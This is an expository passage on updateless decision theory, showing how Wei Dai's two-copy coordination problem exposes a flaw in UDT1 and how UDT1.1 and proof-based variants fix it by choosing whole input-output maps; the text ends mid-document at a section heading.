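# Coordinating copies of an agent that receive different inputs: choosing an input-output map

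## The problem: two copies, two numbers, two options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure what each will bring. Textbook problems mostly have one agent making one choice. Since the 2000s, a small group of researchers has studied agents that are something like programs and may have several instances running at once. Each instance has to choose knowing that the others are choosing by the same reasoning. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, came out of that work. In 2010, Dai found a short problem on which the theory, as first written, seemed to go wrong.

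### The set-up

Omega is a stock character in this literature, a powerful being whose word the agent can trust completely. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. You and the other copy can each choose option A or option B, but you cannot talk to each other. If you choose different options, you each get $10; otherwise, you both get nothing.

The only difficulty is settling which copy takes which letter. The two copies always receive the same amount, so neither can gain at the other's expense, which makes this a common-payoff game. There is also no hidden fact to discover, such as the contents of a sealed box.

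Four terms recur from here on. A *copy* is one of several running instances of the same decision program, with the same preferences. Its *input* is what it observes before it acts, here the number 1 or 2, and its *output* is the action it returns, A or B. An *input-output map*, or simply a map, gives one output for every possible input. (Many authors write "policy" or "global strategy" for the same thing.) McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes *f* for a single map, so that *f*(1) is the output the map assigns to a copy that sees 1. With two inputs and two outputs there are 2² = 4 maps:

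| Map | Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | A | A | $0 |
| *f*₂ | B | B | $0 |
| *f*₃ | A | B | $10 |
| *f*₄ | B | A | $10 |

Two of these maps, *f*₃ and *f*₄, win equally, but both copies have to follow the same one. If copy 1 follows *f*₃ while copy 2 follows *f*₄, both return A and receive nothing.

The losing maps, *f*₁ and *f*₂, give the same output for both numbers, so a program guarantees the $10 only if its output depends on the number.

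If each copy tosses its own fair coin and picks A on heads and B on tails, it expects $5, because two of the four equally likely combinations pay. A decision rule that expects less than this does worse than chance. No program that ignores its number can do better than $5. If each copy returns A with probability *p* whatever its number, the two picks differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the expected prize is 20*p*(1 − *p*) dollars. This peaks at $5 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1, because the program then always returns the same letter.

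### What would count as a solution

Two people could solve this easily by agreeing on a plan beforehand. A designer has a harder job because both copies run the same program, so the designer cannot give one a program that returns A and the other a program that returns B. The program can read its copy's number, though, so the designer could have it return A on 1 and B on 2. This program wins, but it cannot adapt to a different rule. If Omega instead paid the copies for matching, the same program would earn them nothing, even though matching is no harder than differing.

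So a solution has to be one program, run by both copies, that wins here because it works out what to do from the description of the problem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) similarly seek a general procedure that takes a description of an environment and of one agent within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They grant that no one could run such a procedure. It serves as a standard, because they think someone who cannot say formally what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to build methods that look for it in practice.

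The demand for generality matters because almost any rule does well on a problem chosen to suit it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make the point with what they call alphabetical decision theory, the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does poorly in most dilemmas, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly those agents who follow it. (In Dai's problem it sends both copies to A.)

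Some readers of Dai's problem thought there was nothing to solve. One gave an answer and explained how he had reached it. Another argued that ordinary expected utility maximisation works well if the agent has a suitable habit for breaking ties, and that an agent without the habit will want to acquire it if it expects such problems. Dai objected that this sounded like advice to use the best decision theory, without saying what that theory is. The second reader disagreed, because he thought a deterministic agent should be fine and only agents inclined to randomise might have trouble.

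Dai agreed that the right choice is easy to find, and had supplied a method for finding it along with the problem. He was asking whether an agent can find it through *logical correlation* alone. A logical correlation is a link between the outputs of two computations that holds because of what they compute, without either one causing the other. An agent that relies on it chooses by considering what its own output implies about the outputs of its other instances. Dai also complained that people respond to decision problems by describing how they themselves would decide, when the task is to design an algorithm for that problem and every other problem the agent might face. One reader still did not know what "logical correlation alone" was supposed to mean, or why anyone should want it, since he thought the point was just to make the right decisions.

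On the design question, Dai has the better argument. A person who finds the answer obvious is probably relying on a convention, such as pairing the first number with the first letter, and a program has no such convention unless its author supplies one. Determinism is not enough either, since a program that always returns A is deterministic and earns $0. The tie-breaking suggestion is stronger because a designer could write down a tie-breaking habit, although its success depends on what the agent is breaking a tie between.

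A designer who wants the $10 can use any general method that works, whether or not it involves logical correlation. Logical correlation matters here because several decision theories had relied on it to make copies cooperate, and Dai himself had assumed it would be sufficient in UDT. Understanding why that assumption was reasonable requires a little of the theory.

### Why an agent should take its copies into account

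Most decision theories start from expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the agent should take the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, *x* is what the agent has observed, and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)$ is the probability that outcome $o_j$ comes about in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a* after observing *x*. The rival theories share this formula but differ in how the agent should build the hypothetical scenario, which the hooked arrow represents. For copy 1 in Dai's problem, with utility measured in dollars, the expected utility of A is 10 times the probability that copy 2 returns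 B in the scenario where copy 1 returns A. That probability depends on what copy 1 should suppose about copy 2 in that scenario.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent treats its action as evidence and considers how probable each outcome is given that action. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent considers what would happen if it changed its action and everything the action doesn't affect stayed the same.

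The standard example of the difference is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

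A CDT agent knows that her choice has no effect on her twin's, so she treats the probability *p* that her twin cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then brings her 1,000,000*p* dollars on average. Defecting brings 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 for any *p*, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each of them gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin cooperates too.

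Philosophers still disagree about which of the two is right. Soares and Fallenstein report that many decision theorists consider it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself, since defecting gives a better outcome whatever the copy does. Their opponents reply that the two actions must match, so the only relevant comparison is between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation, but they say that what a designer should do depends on whether they control one copy or both. Someone who can alter one agent's code after the copying and before it acts should make that agent defect, as CDT correctly advises. But CDT is the wrong choice for someone writing the algorithm that both copies will run. The designer in Dai's problem is always in this second position, because both copies run the same code.

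The copy need not be perfect for the argument to work. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to take the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action 10% of the time. With the dollar payoffs above, cooperating is worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how AI agents learn alongside each other, starts with an agent playing the dilemma against an exact copy and then generalises to agents whose policies share some functional subroutines. Because both policies may have a common cause, an agent's beliefs about its own behaviour become linked to its beliefs about the others' behaviour.

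What justifies the cooperator, if not causation? Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Ask each for 6288 + 1048 and each will display 7336. Neither display causes the other, yet anyone who has seen one can be fairly sure of the other, because both machines compute the same sum. This is logical correlation, and three related theories make use of it:

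- In timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky developed, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the abstract computation it is running.
- In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, it chooses the output of its decision function that would have the best consequences wherever that function is computed.
- In UDT1, Dai's first version of UDT, it takes the input it has received and returns the output with the best expected result, counting what that output implies about its other instances and judging by the probabilities it held before the input arrived.

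When an agent of any of these types plays against its twin, it has to suppose that the twin will choose whichever option it is considering. It prefers the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation to the $1,000 from mutual defection, so it cooperates.

### Copies that must act differently

The twins succeed by doing the same thing, and to do so they need only infer that the same function returns the same output when given the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent does not imagine that her decision function could return one output today and another tomorrow *on the same input*.

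In Dai's problem the copies receive different inputs. They are like two identical calculators, one adding 6288 and 1048 and the other adding 6288 and 1049. That the calculators are identical is no reason to expect their displays to match. Likewise, *f*(1) and *f*(2) are values of the same function but can differ, so knowing that both copies run the same program rules out none of the four rows in the table. To coordinate through logical correlation, a copy needs some further reason to believe that the other copy's output is related to its own in a particular way.

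A CDT agent also has trouble coordinating with its copy. If copy 1 assigns a fixed probability *q* to copy 2 returning A, then A is worth 10(1 − *q*) dollars and B is worth 10*q*, so copy 1 should pick the letter it thinks copy 2 is less likely to pick. If copy 2 has the same opinion about copy 1, it picks the same letter and they both lose. They win if copy 1 expects copy 2 to pick B and copy 2 expects copy 1 to pick A, but CDT doesn't determine those expectations.

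One commenter doubted that Dai's problem differs much from the prisoner's dilemma. He saw it as essentially the same dilemma, except that the two players' options lack a convenient shared label, "cooperate". He asked what would happen if Omega told the copies to give the same answer but still handed them different numbers, and thought the change should make no difference. He has a point about the structure, since swapping the names of A and B for copy 2 only turns Dai's problem into a matching game with the same payoffs.

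The labels still matter when testing a program. In the matching game, any deterministic program that ignores its number wins, even if nothing in it deals with coordination. In Dai's version, such a program always loses. A designer who tested a decision rule only on problems where the copies should act alike could easily mistake a program that ignores its number for one that can coordinate.

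## Choosing the best output for the input received, and how it fails

UDT1 takes its number as an input, so it can return A on 1 and B on 2. Whether it does depends on how it calculates the consequences of each letter. Dai described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return a string Y. The question is what S should be, so "run S" is not a useful answer.

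Dai asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with X gets Y back, which may affect what it does next. The choice also affects some programs that never call S, such as those that call a subroutine that always returns the same output as S, matches S only on some inputs, or returns just the first bit of S's output. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S inside it, so an agent's preferences about the world become preferences about how certain programs run. The agent acts on those preferences by choosing what S returns.

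### The rule in symbols

McAllister lists what a designer has to specify to build a UDT1 agent. An *execution history* is a full record of what a program does when it runs.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Dai's problem |
|---|---|---|
| $P_1, P_2, \dots$ | the programs the agent cares about | one program, which runs UDT1 on 1 and again on 2 |
| $\mathbf{X}$ | the inputs the agent might receive | 1 and 2 |
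| $\mathbf{Y}$ | the outputs it might return | A and B |
| $\mathbf{E}$ | the possible courses of events, each giving one execution history for every program | AA, AB, BA, BB (copy 1's letter first) |
| $U(E)$ | the utility of a course of events | 10 for AB and BA, 0 for AA and BB |
| $M(X, Y, E)$ | the probability that events would go as in $E$ if the agent returned $Y$ on input $X$ | left to the designer |

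On receiving an input $X$, the agent computes an expected utility for every output $Y$ it could return:

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

It then returns the output with the highest total. The sum is the ordinary expected-utility calculation, with $M$ supplying the probabilities.

The unusual part is $M$, which Dai calls the *mathematical intuition*. A real agent lacks the reasoning power to deduce everything that follows from S returning Y, so it has to use probabilities about mathematical facts. Nobody knew how to assign these probabilities properly, so Dai assumed that the agent had a subroutine for doing so and called the matter an open problem. McAllister's definition requires only that the probabilities add up to 1 for each choice of $X$ and $Y$. It doesn't specify how much of the programs' source code $M$ has access to. As a result, two UDT1 agents can act differently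 on the same problem because their designers gave them different mathematical intuitions.

UDT1 uses the input $X$ only to identify which of the program's outputs the agent is choosing. Most decision theories treat an observation as evidence, so the agent rules out the worlds in which it would not have seen $X$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest. UDT1 does not update this way, so the worlds where $X$ never comes up keep their weight. LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT1 as evidential decision theory with the observations dropped, so that the agent makes the choice it would have liked to commit to beforehand.

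Dai's first example, *counterfactual mugging*, shows why anyone would want this. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the agent sees heads. Paying is a pure loss if the agent now ignores the tails world, but UDT1 still gives that world a weight of one half. If returning "pay" raises the probability of a favourable prediction by δ, then paying gains ½ × 10,000δ dollars on average and costs ½ × 100. UDT1 therefore pays whenever δ exceeds 1%, even if Omega is a fairly poor predictor.

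In that problem the agent chooses on only one input, "heads", so choosing the best output for that input also chooses the best map. Dai's copies choose on two inputs, and the payoff depends on both choices together.

### UDT1 on Dai's problem

Take the copy that sees 1. When it considers returning A, its mathematical intuition should give no weight to BA or BB, since in those histories copy 1 returns B. All the probability goes to AA and AB. Write $r_A$ for the share that goes to AB, which is the probability that copy 2 returns a different letter if copy 1 returns A. Write $r_B$ for the matching probability when copy 1 returns B. Then

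$$EU_1(A) = 10\, r_A \qquad EU_1(B) = 10\, r_B$$

and the copy returns whichever letter it thinks the other copy is more likely to differ from.

In his 2010 post, Dai considered two answers that the mathematical intuition might give. In one, "A here" implies "A there". By symmetry, "B here" then implies "B there", so both probabilities are 0 and both letters are worth $0. The copy falls back on a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first letter in the alphabet. Copy 2 does the same, so both return A and receive nothing.

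Now suppose that "A here" implies "B there". By symmetry, "B here" implies "A there", so both probabilities are 1 and both letters are worth $10. This is again a tie, so the copy might as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way about its own number and also returns A, so both get $0, although each had been certain of getting $10.

Dai concluded that neither implication could be right. His argument also applies to uncertain copies. If copy 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that copy 2 will return a different letter, whichever letter copy 1 returns, then both letters have an expected value of $7. The letters tie whenever $r_A$ and $r_B$ are equal.

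Copy 1 can't avoid this problem by working out what copy 2 will do. To find what UDT1 returns on 2, it has to carry out UDT1's calculation for 2, but that calculation depends on what UDT1 returns on 1, which is what copy 1 is trying to decide. The general difficulty, as described on LessWrong, is that the agent can't know its own actions in every possible world, because the purpose of the calculation is to derive them, yet its beliefs about those actions are an important input to the calculation.

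### Where the argument relies on symmetry

Dai's argument uses symmetry twice. He mentions it when he moves from "A here implies A there" to "B here implies B there", which treats the two letters alike. He relies on it again, without using the word, when he says that copy 2 would go through the same reasoning, which treats the two numbers alike.

The symmetry between the letters doesn't matter much. Suppose the mathematical intuition slightly favours A, with $r_A$ = 0.6 and $r_B$ = 0.5. Then copy 1 values A at $6 and B at $5, so it returns A without having to break a tie. If copy 2's intuition favours A in the same way, it also returns A, and the copies still get nothing.

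UDT1 fails because the two numbers are symmetric. Suppose that $M$ gives copy 2 the same probabilities as copy 1 with the roles of the two copies swapped. Swapping the roles doesn't change the payoffs, so $EU_1(A) = EU_2(A)$ and $EU_1(B) = EU_2(B)$. If one letter is better for copy 1, it is also better for copy 2, and both copies choose it. If the letters tie, a tie-breaking rule that ignores the number picks the same letter for both copies. A UDT1 agent with such a rule therefore always gets $0.

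To win for certain, then, UDT1 needs something that treats 1 and 2 differently, either in $M$ or in the tie-breaking rule. A designer could easily write a rule that breaks ties towards A on odd numbers and B on even ones. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are equal, this rule would win the $10, but it would lose the matching game, where the letters would also tie.

McAllister's definition allows an $M$ that treats the numbers differently, and some defenders of UDT1 have argued that a sound mathematical intuition would do so. Dai could find nothing in UDT1 itself that would make this happen. His argument shows that an agent can follow the rule exactly and still fail his problem, though not that every UDT1 agent fails it. It also shows that success depends on a part of the theory that nobody had specified.

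### A loss without a tie

Dai's problem has two equally good maps, but UDT1 can also have trouble when one map is clearly better than all the others, as in an example from the LessWrong article. Someone flips a coin, shows it to a UDT1 agent, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing.

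| | On the other face, picks $10 | On the other face, picks $20 |
|---|---|---|
| **On this face, picks $10** | $10 | $0 |
| **On this face, picks $20** | $0 | $20 |

Any sensible plan made before the toss would be to pick $20 on both faces. UDT1, however, doesn't choose a plan. Suppose the agent sees heads and gives probability *q* to its counterpart on tails picking $20, whatever the agent itself picks. Picking $20 is then worth 20*q* dollars and picking $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*). It picks $20 only if

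$$20q > 10(1 - q), \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

An updateless agent should also count the tails world, but this doesn't change the threshold. If the coin lands tails, the payment depends on the same pair of answers, so each option has the same value in both worlds.

An agent with *q* = 0.3 values the $20 option at $6 and the $10 option at $7, so it picks $10. On tails, the same program with the same prior makes the same calculation and also picks $10. It receives $10 each time, when it could have had $20.

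The article says only that UDT1 *can* choose the $10, depending on its prior, which is about all the example supports. The calculation above assumes that the agent's own pick gives it no evidence about its counterpart's. If the agent instead thinks the coin face makes no difference to its reasoning, it expects the counterpart to match whatever it picks, so it takes the $20. More generally, UDT1 picks the $10 only if it thinks a match is more than twice as likely when it picks $10 as when it picks $20. This takes a prior in which the two picks are loosely linked and the counterpart probably picks $10. The size of the prizes also matters. If the larger prize were $1,000, the agent would pick the $10 only if *q* were below about 1%.

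More inputs make the problem worse. Suppose a six-sided die replaces the coin, and the agent is paid only if its answers on all six faces agree. If it thinks each of the other five answers has an independent 40% chance of being $20, then picking $20 has an expected value of 20 × 0.4⁵, or about 20 cents. Picking $10 has an expected value of 10 × 0.6⁵, or about 78 cents, so the agent picks $10. With a coin and the same 40% chance, it would have picked $20, because the expected values would have been $8 for $20 and $6 for $10.

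### Best replies that add up to a bad whole

An updateless agent has trouble escaping a pessimistic prior because it doesn't judge its options by what it has learned since. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, raises this objection to updateless theories in general. He argues that priors are just mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. He is especially worried about agents that keep their earlier beliefs about logic as well as about the world, since one early mistake about mathematics could make such an agent follow a stupid strategy forever. An agent's belief about what its own program returns on tails is a belief about logic.

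In the coin problem, though, correcting the belief wouldn't help. Suppose the agent with *q* = 0.3 thinks for longer and works out that it picks $10 on tails, as it had suspected. Then *q* falls to 0, so picking $10 on heads is worth $10 and picking $20 is worth nothing. Picking $10 on heads is the best reply to picking $10 on tails, and vice versa.

Picking $10 on both faces is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. The players here are the same agent on heads and on tails, in another common-payoff game. Picking $20 on both faces is also a Nash equilibrium, and both players prefer it. Moving from $10 to $20 requires changing both choices at once, because changing only one reduces the payoff to zero. UDT1 considers one output at a time, so it can settle on outputs that are each the best reply to the others even when a different combination would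 be better.

UDT1 fails in a slightly different way in Dai's problem, because returning A on both numbers isn't an equilibrium. If copy 2 returns A, copy 1 does better by returning B. Each copy's letter is a best reply only to what it believes about the other copy, and those beliefs don't pick out one of the two good maps. In each problem, the value of one output depends on the others, but UDT1 never compares complete sets of outputs.

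### How Dai came to see it

When Dai explained how UDT1 would solve sample problems, he often described it as finding the function that best satisfied its preferences, then returning that function's output for the input received. His 2009 definition instead finds only the best output for the input received. Dai had assumed that this second procedure would automatically lead to the first, because UDT1 takes account of the logical correlations between its instances.

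His examples gave him little reason to doubt this. Counterfactual mugging has only one input that calls for a choice. In another example from the 2009 post, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw predicts how likely the next ball is to be red. The inputs are the sequences of balls drawn so far, and the score is a sum with one term for each prediction, so the agent can improve each prediction without making the others worse. When Dai suggested how a program might approximate the right predictions by brute force, he had it generate random functions from sequences to predictions, calculate the average score from implementing each one, and keep looking until it found a good one. This procedure searches over whole maps, whereas the post's official rule searches over single outputs.

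Dai published the two-copy problem in February 2010, six months after the original post, and called the gap a bug in UDT1. The two procedures are still easy to confuse. In 2024, a reader of his posts said he had thought UDT found the best overall policy by definition, and Dai quoted the opening of his 2010 post to explain that the original version did not.

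## Choosing the whole map first: UDT1.1

Dai revised the rule to do what he had already been describing. An agent that follows the new version, UDT1.1, compares complete input-output maps and chooses one before it uses its input. Each copy then needs its number only to look up its own output in the chosen map, which covers both copies.

### The rule, step by step

McAllister builds a UDT1.1 agent from the same parts as a UDT1 agent, with two changes. The designer also supplies a set $\mathbf{I}$ of the maps that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing. The mathematical intuition then takes a map in place of an input and an output, so that $M(f, E)$ is the probability that events would go as in $E$ if the agent implemented $f$. On receiving an input, the agent

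1. sets the input aside;
2. lists the maps in $\mathbf{I}$;
3. computes the expected utility of each one,

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

4. picks the map with the highest total, using a fixed tie-breaking rule if several maps share it;
5. looks up the input in that map and returns the output it finds there.

The agent uses its input only in the final lookup. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers which map it chose never has to calculate an expected utility again. He defines the chosen map as the one with the highest total, which doesn't settle ties. Dai had his agent take the earlier of two tied maps but didn't state a general rule, so a designer has to specify one.

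### The rule on the two problems

For Dai's two copies, the maps *f*₁ to *f*₄ lead to the courses of events AA, BB, AB and BA, so their expected utilities are 0, 0, 10 and 10. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition had to supply a probability for the other copy's letter. In UDT1.1, a map already contains both letters, so the rules of the game determine the outcome and the mathematical intuition gives all the probability to a single course of events. The agent chooses *f*₃ because it comes before *f*₄ in the list. Copy 1 looks up 1 and returns A, copy 2 looks up 2 and returns B, and each gets $10.

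The same program also wins the matching game, where Omega pays the copies for returning the same letter. In that game, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are worth $10 and the other two maps are worth nothing, so the agent chooses *f*₁ and both copies return A.

In the coin problem, where the agent gets $10 or $20 only if it gives the same answer on both faces, the four maps are worth $10, $20, $0 and $0. UDT1.1 picks the map that answers $20 on both faces. The agent no longer needs to estimate what it would have said on the other face, so a pessimistic estimate can't mislead it. With a die there are 64 maps. One pays $20, one pays $10 and the other 62 pay nothing. UDT1.1 still gets the $20, whereas the UDT1 agent got $10.

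We should expect this in general because the outputs UDT1 would return on each input together make up a map, and that map is on UDT1.1's list. If the agent judges the maps accurately, the one it picks must be at least as good. Soares and Fallenstein make the similar point that an agent that chooses a whole policy can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but the reverse isn't always true.

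### Why the tie is now harmless

Dai's problem still produces a tie, but the tie is now between two maps instead of two letters. The copies need to choose the same map, and they do, because they work from the same list of maps, probabilities, utilities and tie-breaking rule. Each copy uses its number only at the end, to look up its letter in the map, and the two letters differ.

One reader objected that a copy that has already seen the 1 can't choose a whole map, only the map's value at 1. Another replied that the copy may have received the 1 but not yet processed it. He considered it a matter of language whether one copy's choice "controls" the other's or merely has it as a side effect. His reply seems sufficient for a designer, since the copies coordinate as long as they do the same calculation, whatever we call the link between them.

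The guarantee fails if the tie-break depends on anything that differs between the copies. Suppose each copy tosses its own coin to decide between *f*₃ and *f*₄. Half the time they choose the same map and win. The other half, one follows *f*₃ and the other *f*₄, so they return the same letter. Their expected payoff is $5, the same as if they had tossed coins for the letters directly.

A tie-break that uses the copy's number is worse. If copy 1 takes the first of the tied maps and copy 2 takes the second, then copy 1 follows *f*₃ and returns A, while copy 2 follows *f*₄ and also returns A, so they always get nothing. A UDT1 agent could win Dai's problem by breaking ties differently on different numbers, but a UDT1.1 agent that does this loses.

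The order of the list can cause the same failure in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose each copy writes the maps from its own point of view, with "my letter" first and "the other copy's letter" second. Both copies find that "A for me, B for the other" comes first among the winners, so both choose it and return A. No line of the program breaks a tie by number, but the meaning of each entry in the list depends on the copy's number.

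Randomness does no harm if the copies share it. They could use a coin toss that both can see, or a random number that the program stored before Omega copied it.

None of these faults matters when one map is better than all the others. If AB pays each copy $12 and BA pays each $10, there is no tie to break, and UDT1.1 picks *f*₃. A game like this came up in the discussion under the post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. One participant had suggested that UDT1.1 basically amounts to assuming some kind of tie-breaking. The poster replied that every decision theory needs tie-breaking, and that UDT1 fails even when the agents prefer one of the two splits, because there is no obvious proof that the first agent's choice leads to any particular utility.

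The poster is right that UDT1.1 adds more than a tie-break, but the example only works against an agent that insists on proof. A UDT1 agent that works with probabilities might think that the other copy has the same chance *r* of differing from it whichever letter it returns. Copy 1 then values A at 12*r* dollars and B at 10*r*, so it returns A. Copy 2 values B at 12*r* and A at 10*r*, so it returns B, and they win the larger prize. The unequal prizes give the numbers 1 and 2 different roles, which Dai's equal prizes did not. But success still depends on the copies' beliefs. If copy 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that copy 2 will return A regardless, it values A at $4.80 and B at $6, and returns B.

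### Searching for proofs instead of estimating

UDT1.1 still relies on a mathematical intuition that nobody has specified. One alternative is to have the agent prove what would follow from its choice. Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise 2011 model of this kind. In the model, the agent lives in a deterministic universe whose program it knows, and takes a single action. It searches a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, for proofs that a particular action leads to a particular utility. A theory that uses first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition is called *ambient decision theory*.

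Soares and Fallenstein give a version that searches over maps. It takes a program E() for the environment, which computes an outcome, and a program A() for the agent, which computes a map. It also has a list of outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of maps. Starting with the best outcome, the algorithm goes through the maps in order and returns the first map *f* for which it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that "if A() = *f*, then E() = this outcome". If it finds no proof for any map, it moves to the next outcome. If it runs out of outcomes, it returns the first map on the list.

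In Dai's problem the outcomes are $10 and then $0. E() runs A() to get a map, applies the map to 1 and to 2, and pays $10 if the letters differ. The search begins with $10:

- With *f*₁, both letters are A and E() pays nothing, so the search finds no proof of $10.
- With *f*₂, both letters are B, and again there is no proof.
- With *f*₃, the letters are A and B. A short proof shows that E() pays $10, so the algorithm returns *f*₃.

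It never reaches *f*₄, because the search order has already broken the tie. Both copies run the same search, and each then looks up its own number in the map it finds. In the coin problem, the search begins with $20, and only the map that picks $20 on both faces has a proof.

The step for *f*₁ raises a difficulty, because in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If Peano arithmetic could prove that A() does not return *f*₁, it could also prove that returning *f*₁ would lead to $10, and the algorithm would choose a losing map based on that worthless proof. Soares and Fallenstein, drawing on Benson-Tilsen, explain why this can't happen when the agent is reasoning about itself. If there were a proof that A() does not return *f*₁, the search would find the worthless proof and return *f*₁, contradicting what had been proved. So no such proof exists as long as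 Peano arithmetic is consistent.

The protection works only for an agent that reasons about its own algorithm. Suppose someone uses the search to find the best map for a different program that always returns *f*₁. We can prove that this program never returns *f*₂, so we can also prove that if it returned *f*₂, the copies would get $10. The search then selects *f*₂ as the best map, although *f*₂ sends both copies to B. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example and doubt that logical implication is the right way to work out what would happen if a program did something it doesn't do.

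They list other drawbacks. The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Without one, it would search forever for proofs that don't exist, and in Dai's problem it would never get past *f*₁. They accept this because they offer the algorithm as a definition of the best policy and don't expect anyone to run it. The algorithm also has trouble in environments that involve chance, and in settings where Peano arithmetic is too weak to supply the proof, as may happen if other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do.

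A proof for every map also doesn't guarantee a good result against players that aren't copies of the agent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers total 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT is a very good predictor and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Dai's copies can't exploit each other like this, because they always receive the same amount.

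### The button game

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* states a preference for comparing the two theories in terms of proofs. A UDT1 agent that receives an input looks for provable facts about what happens if all its instances with *that* input take a certain action. A UDT1.1 agent looks for provable facts about what happens if all its instances, whatever their inputs, use a certain input-output map.

To bring out the difference, the poster puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Treating them as two instances of one agent gives four maps:

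| Map | Instructions 1 and 1 | Instructions 1 and 2 | Instructions 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button named | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Press the other button | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always press 1 | $500 | $100 | $0 |
| Always press 2 | $0 | $100 | $500 |

A UDT1.1 agent can prove that the first map yields $500 whatever the instructions are, so it obeys. A UDT1 agent told to press 1 looks for a proof that the prize is $500 if every instance with that instruction obeys. But the other player may be told to press 2, and then the prize depends on what the agent does on a different input. The poster sees no easy way to find such a proof and concludes that UDT1 can't solve the game.

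Another participant couldn't see why the game needed UDT1.1. It is better to obey, he pointed out, unless the agent thinks its obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. The numbers favour him even more than that. Let *s* be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and *t* the probability that the other player obeys if this one doesn't. Then

$$EU(\text{obey}) = 500s + 100(1 - s) = 100 + 400s$$

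$$EU(\text{disobey}) = 100t$$

Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. They are equal only if *s* is 0 and *t* is 1, when the agent is certain that the other player will do the opposite of whatever it does. Otherwise, a UDT1 agent that works with probabilities obeys, and so does its other instance, and they win the $500. Even a proof-searching UDT1 agent could do the same if it looked for bounds instead of exact amounts, because it can prove these two bounds.

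The poster replied that the proof-based setting separates what the theories do from what people hope they would do. The poster allowed that UDT1 might or might not solve more problems with a mathematical intuition, and that finding out would require a formal account of that intuition. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the button game is still a weaker test than Dai's problem. In Dai's problem, which letter is better depends on what the other copy does, so an agent that ignores correlations has no dominant option to choose.

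The two also disagreed about what UDT1.1 is for. The poster held that it makes more equilibria reachable and has nothing to do with selecting among them. As evidence, the poster described a game with no instructions, in which both players win $100 if they both press 1 and $200 if they both press 2. The game has two equilibria, and a proof-searching UDT1 agent finds the better one because all its instances have the same input. The other participant saw choosing the best map as a way of choosing an equilibrium, and suspected that UDT1 does well in such games only when it assumes helpful correlations.

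The coin problem favours the second participant. A UDT1 agent can get stuck in the equilibrium of picking $10 on both faces, and choosing a whole map rules this out. Switching to proofs doesn't help UDT1 there, because the prize on either face depends on its answer on the other. If it finds no proof and falls back on the first option in its list, it wins whichever prize the designer happened to list first.

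### What counts as the input

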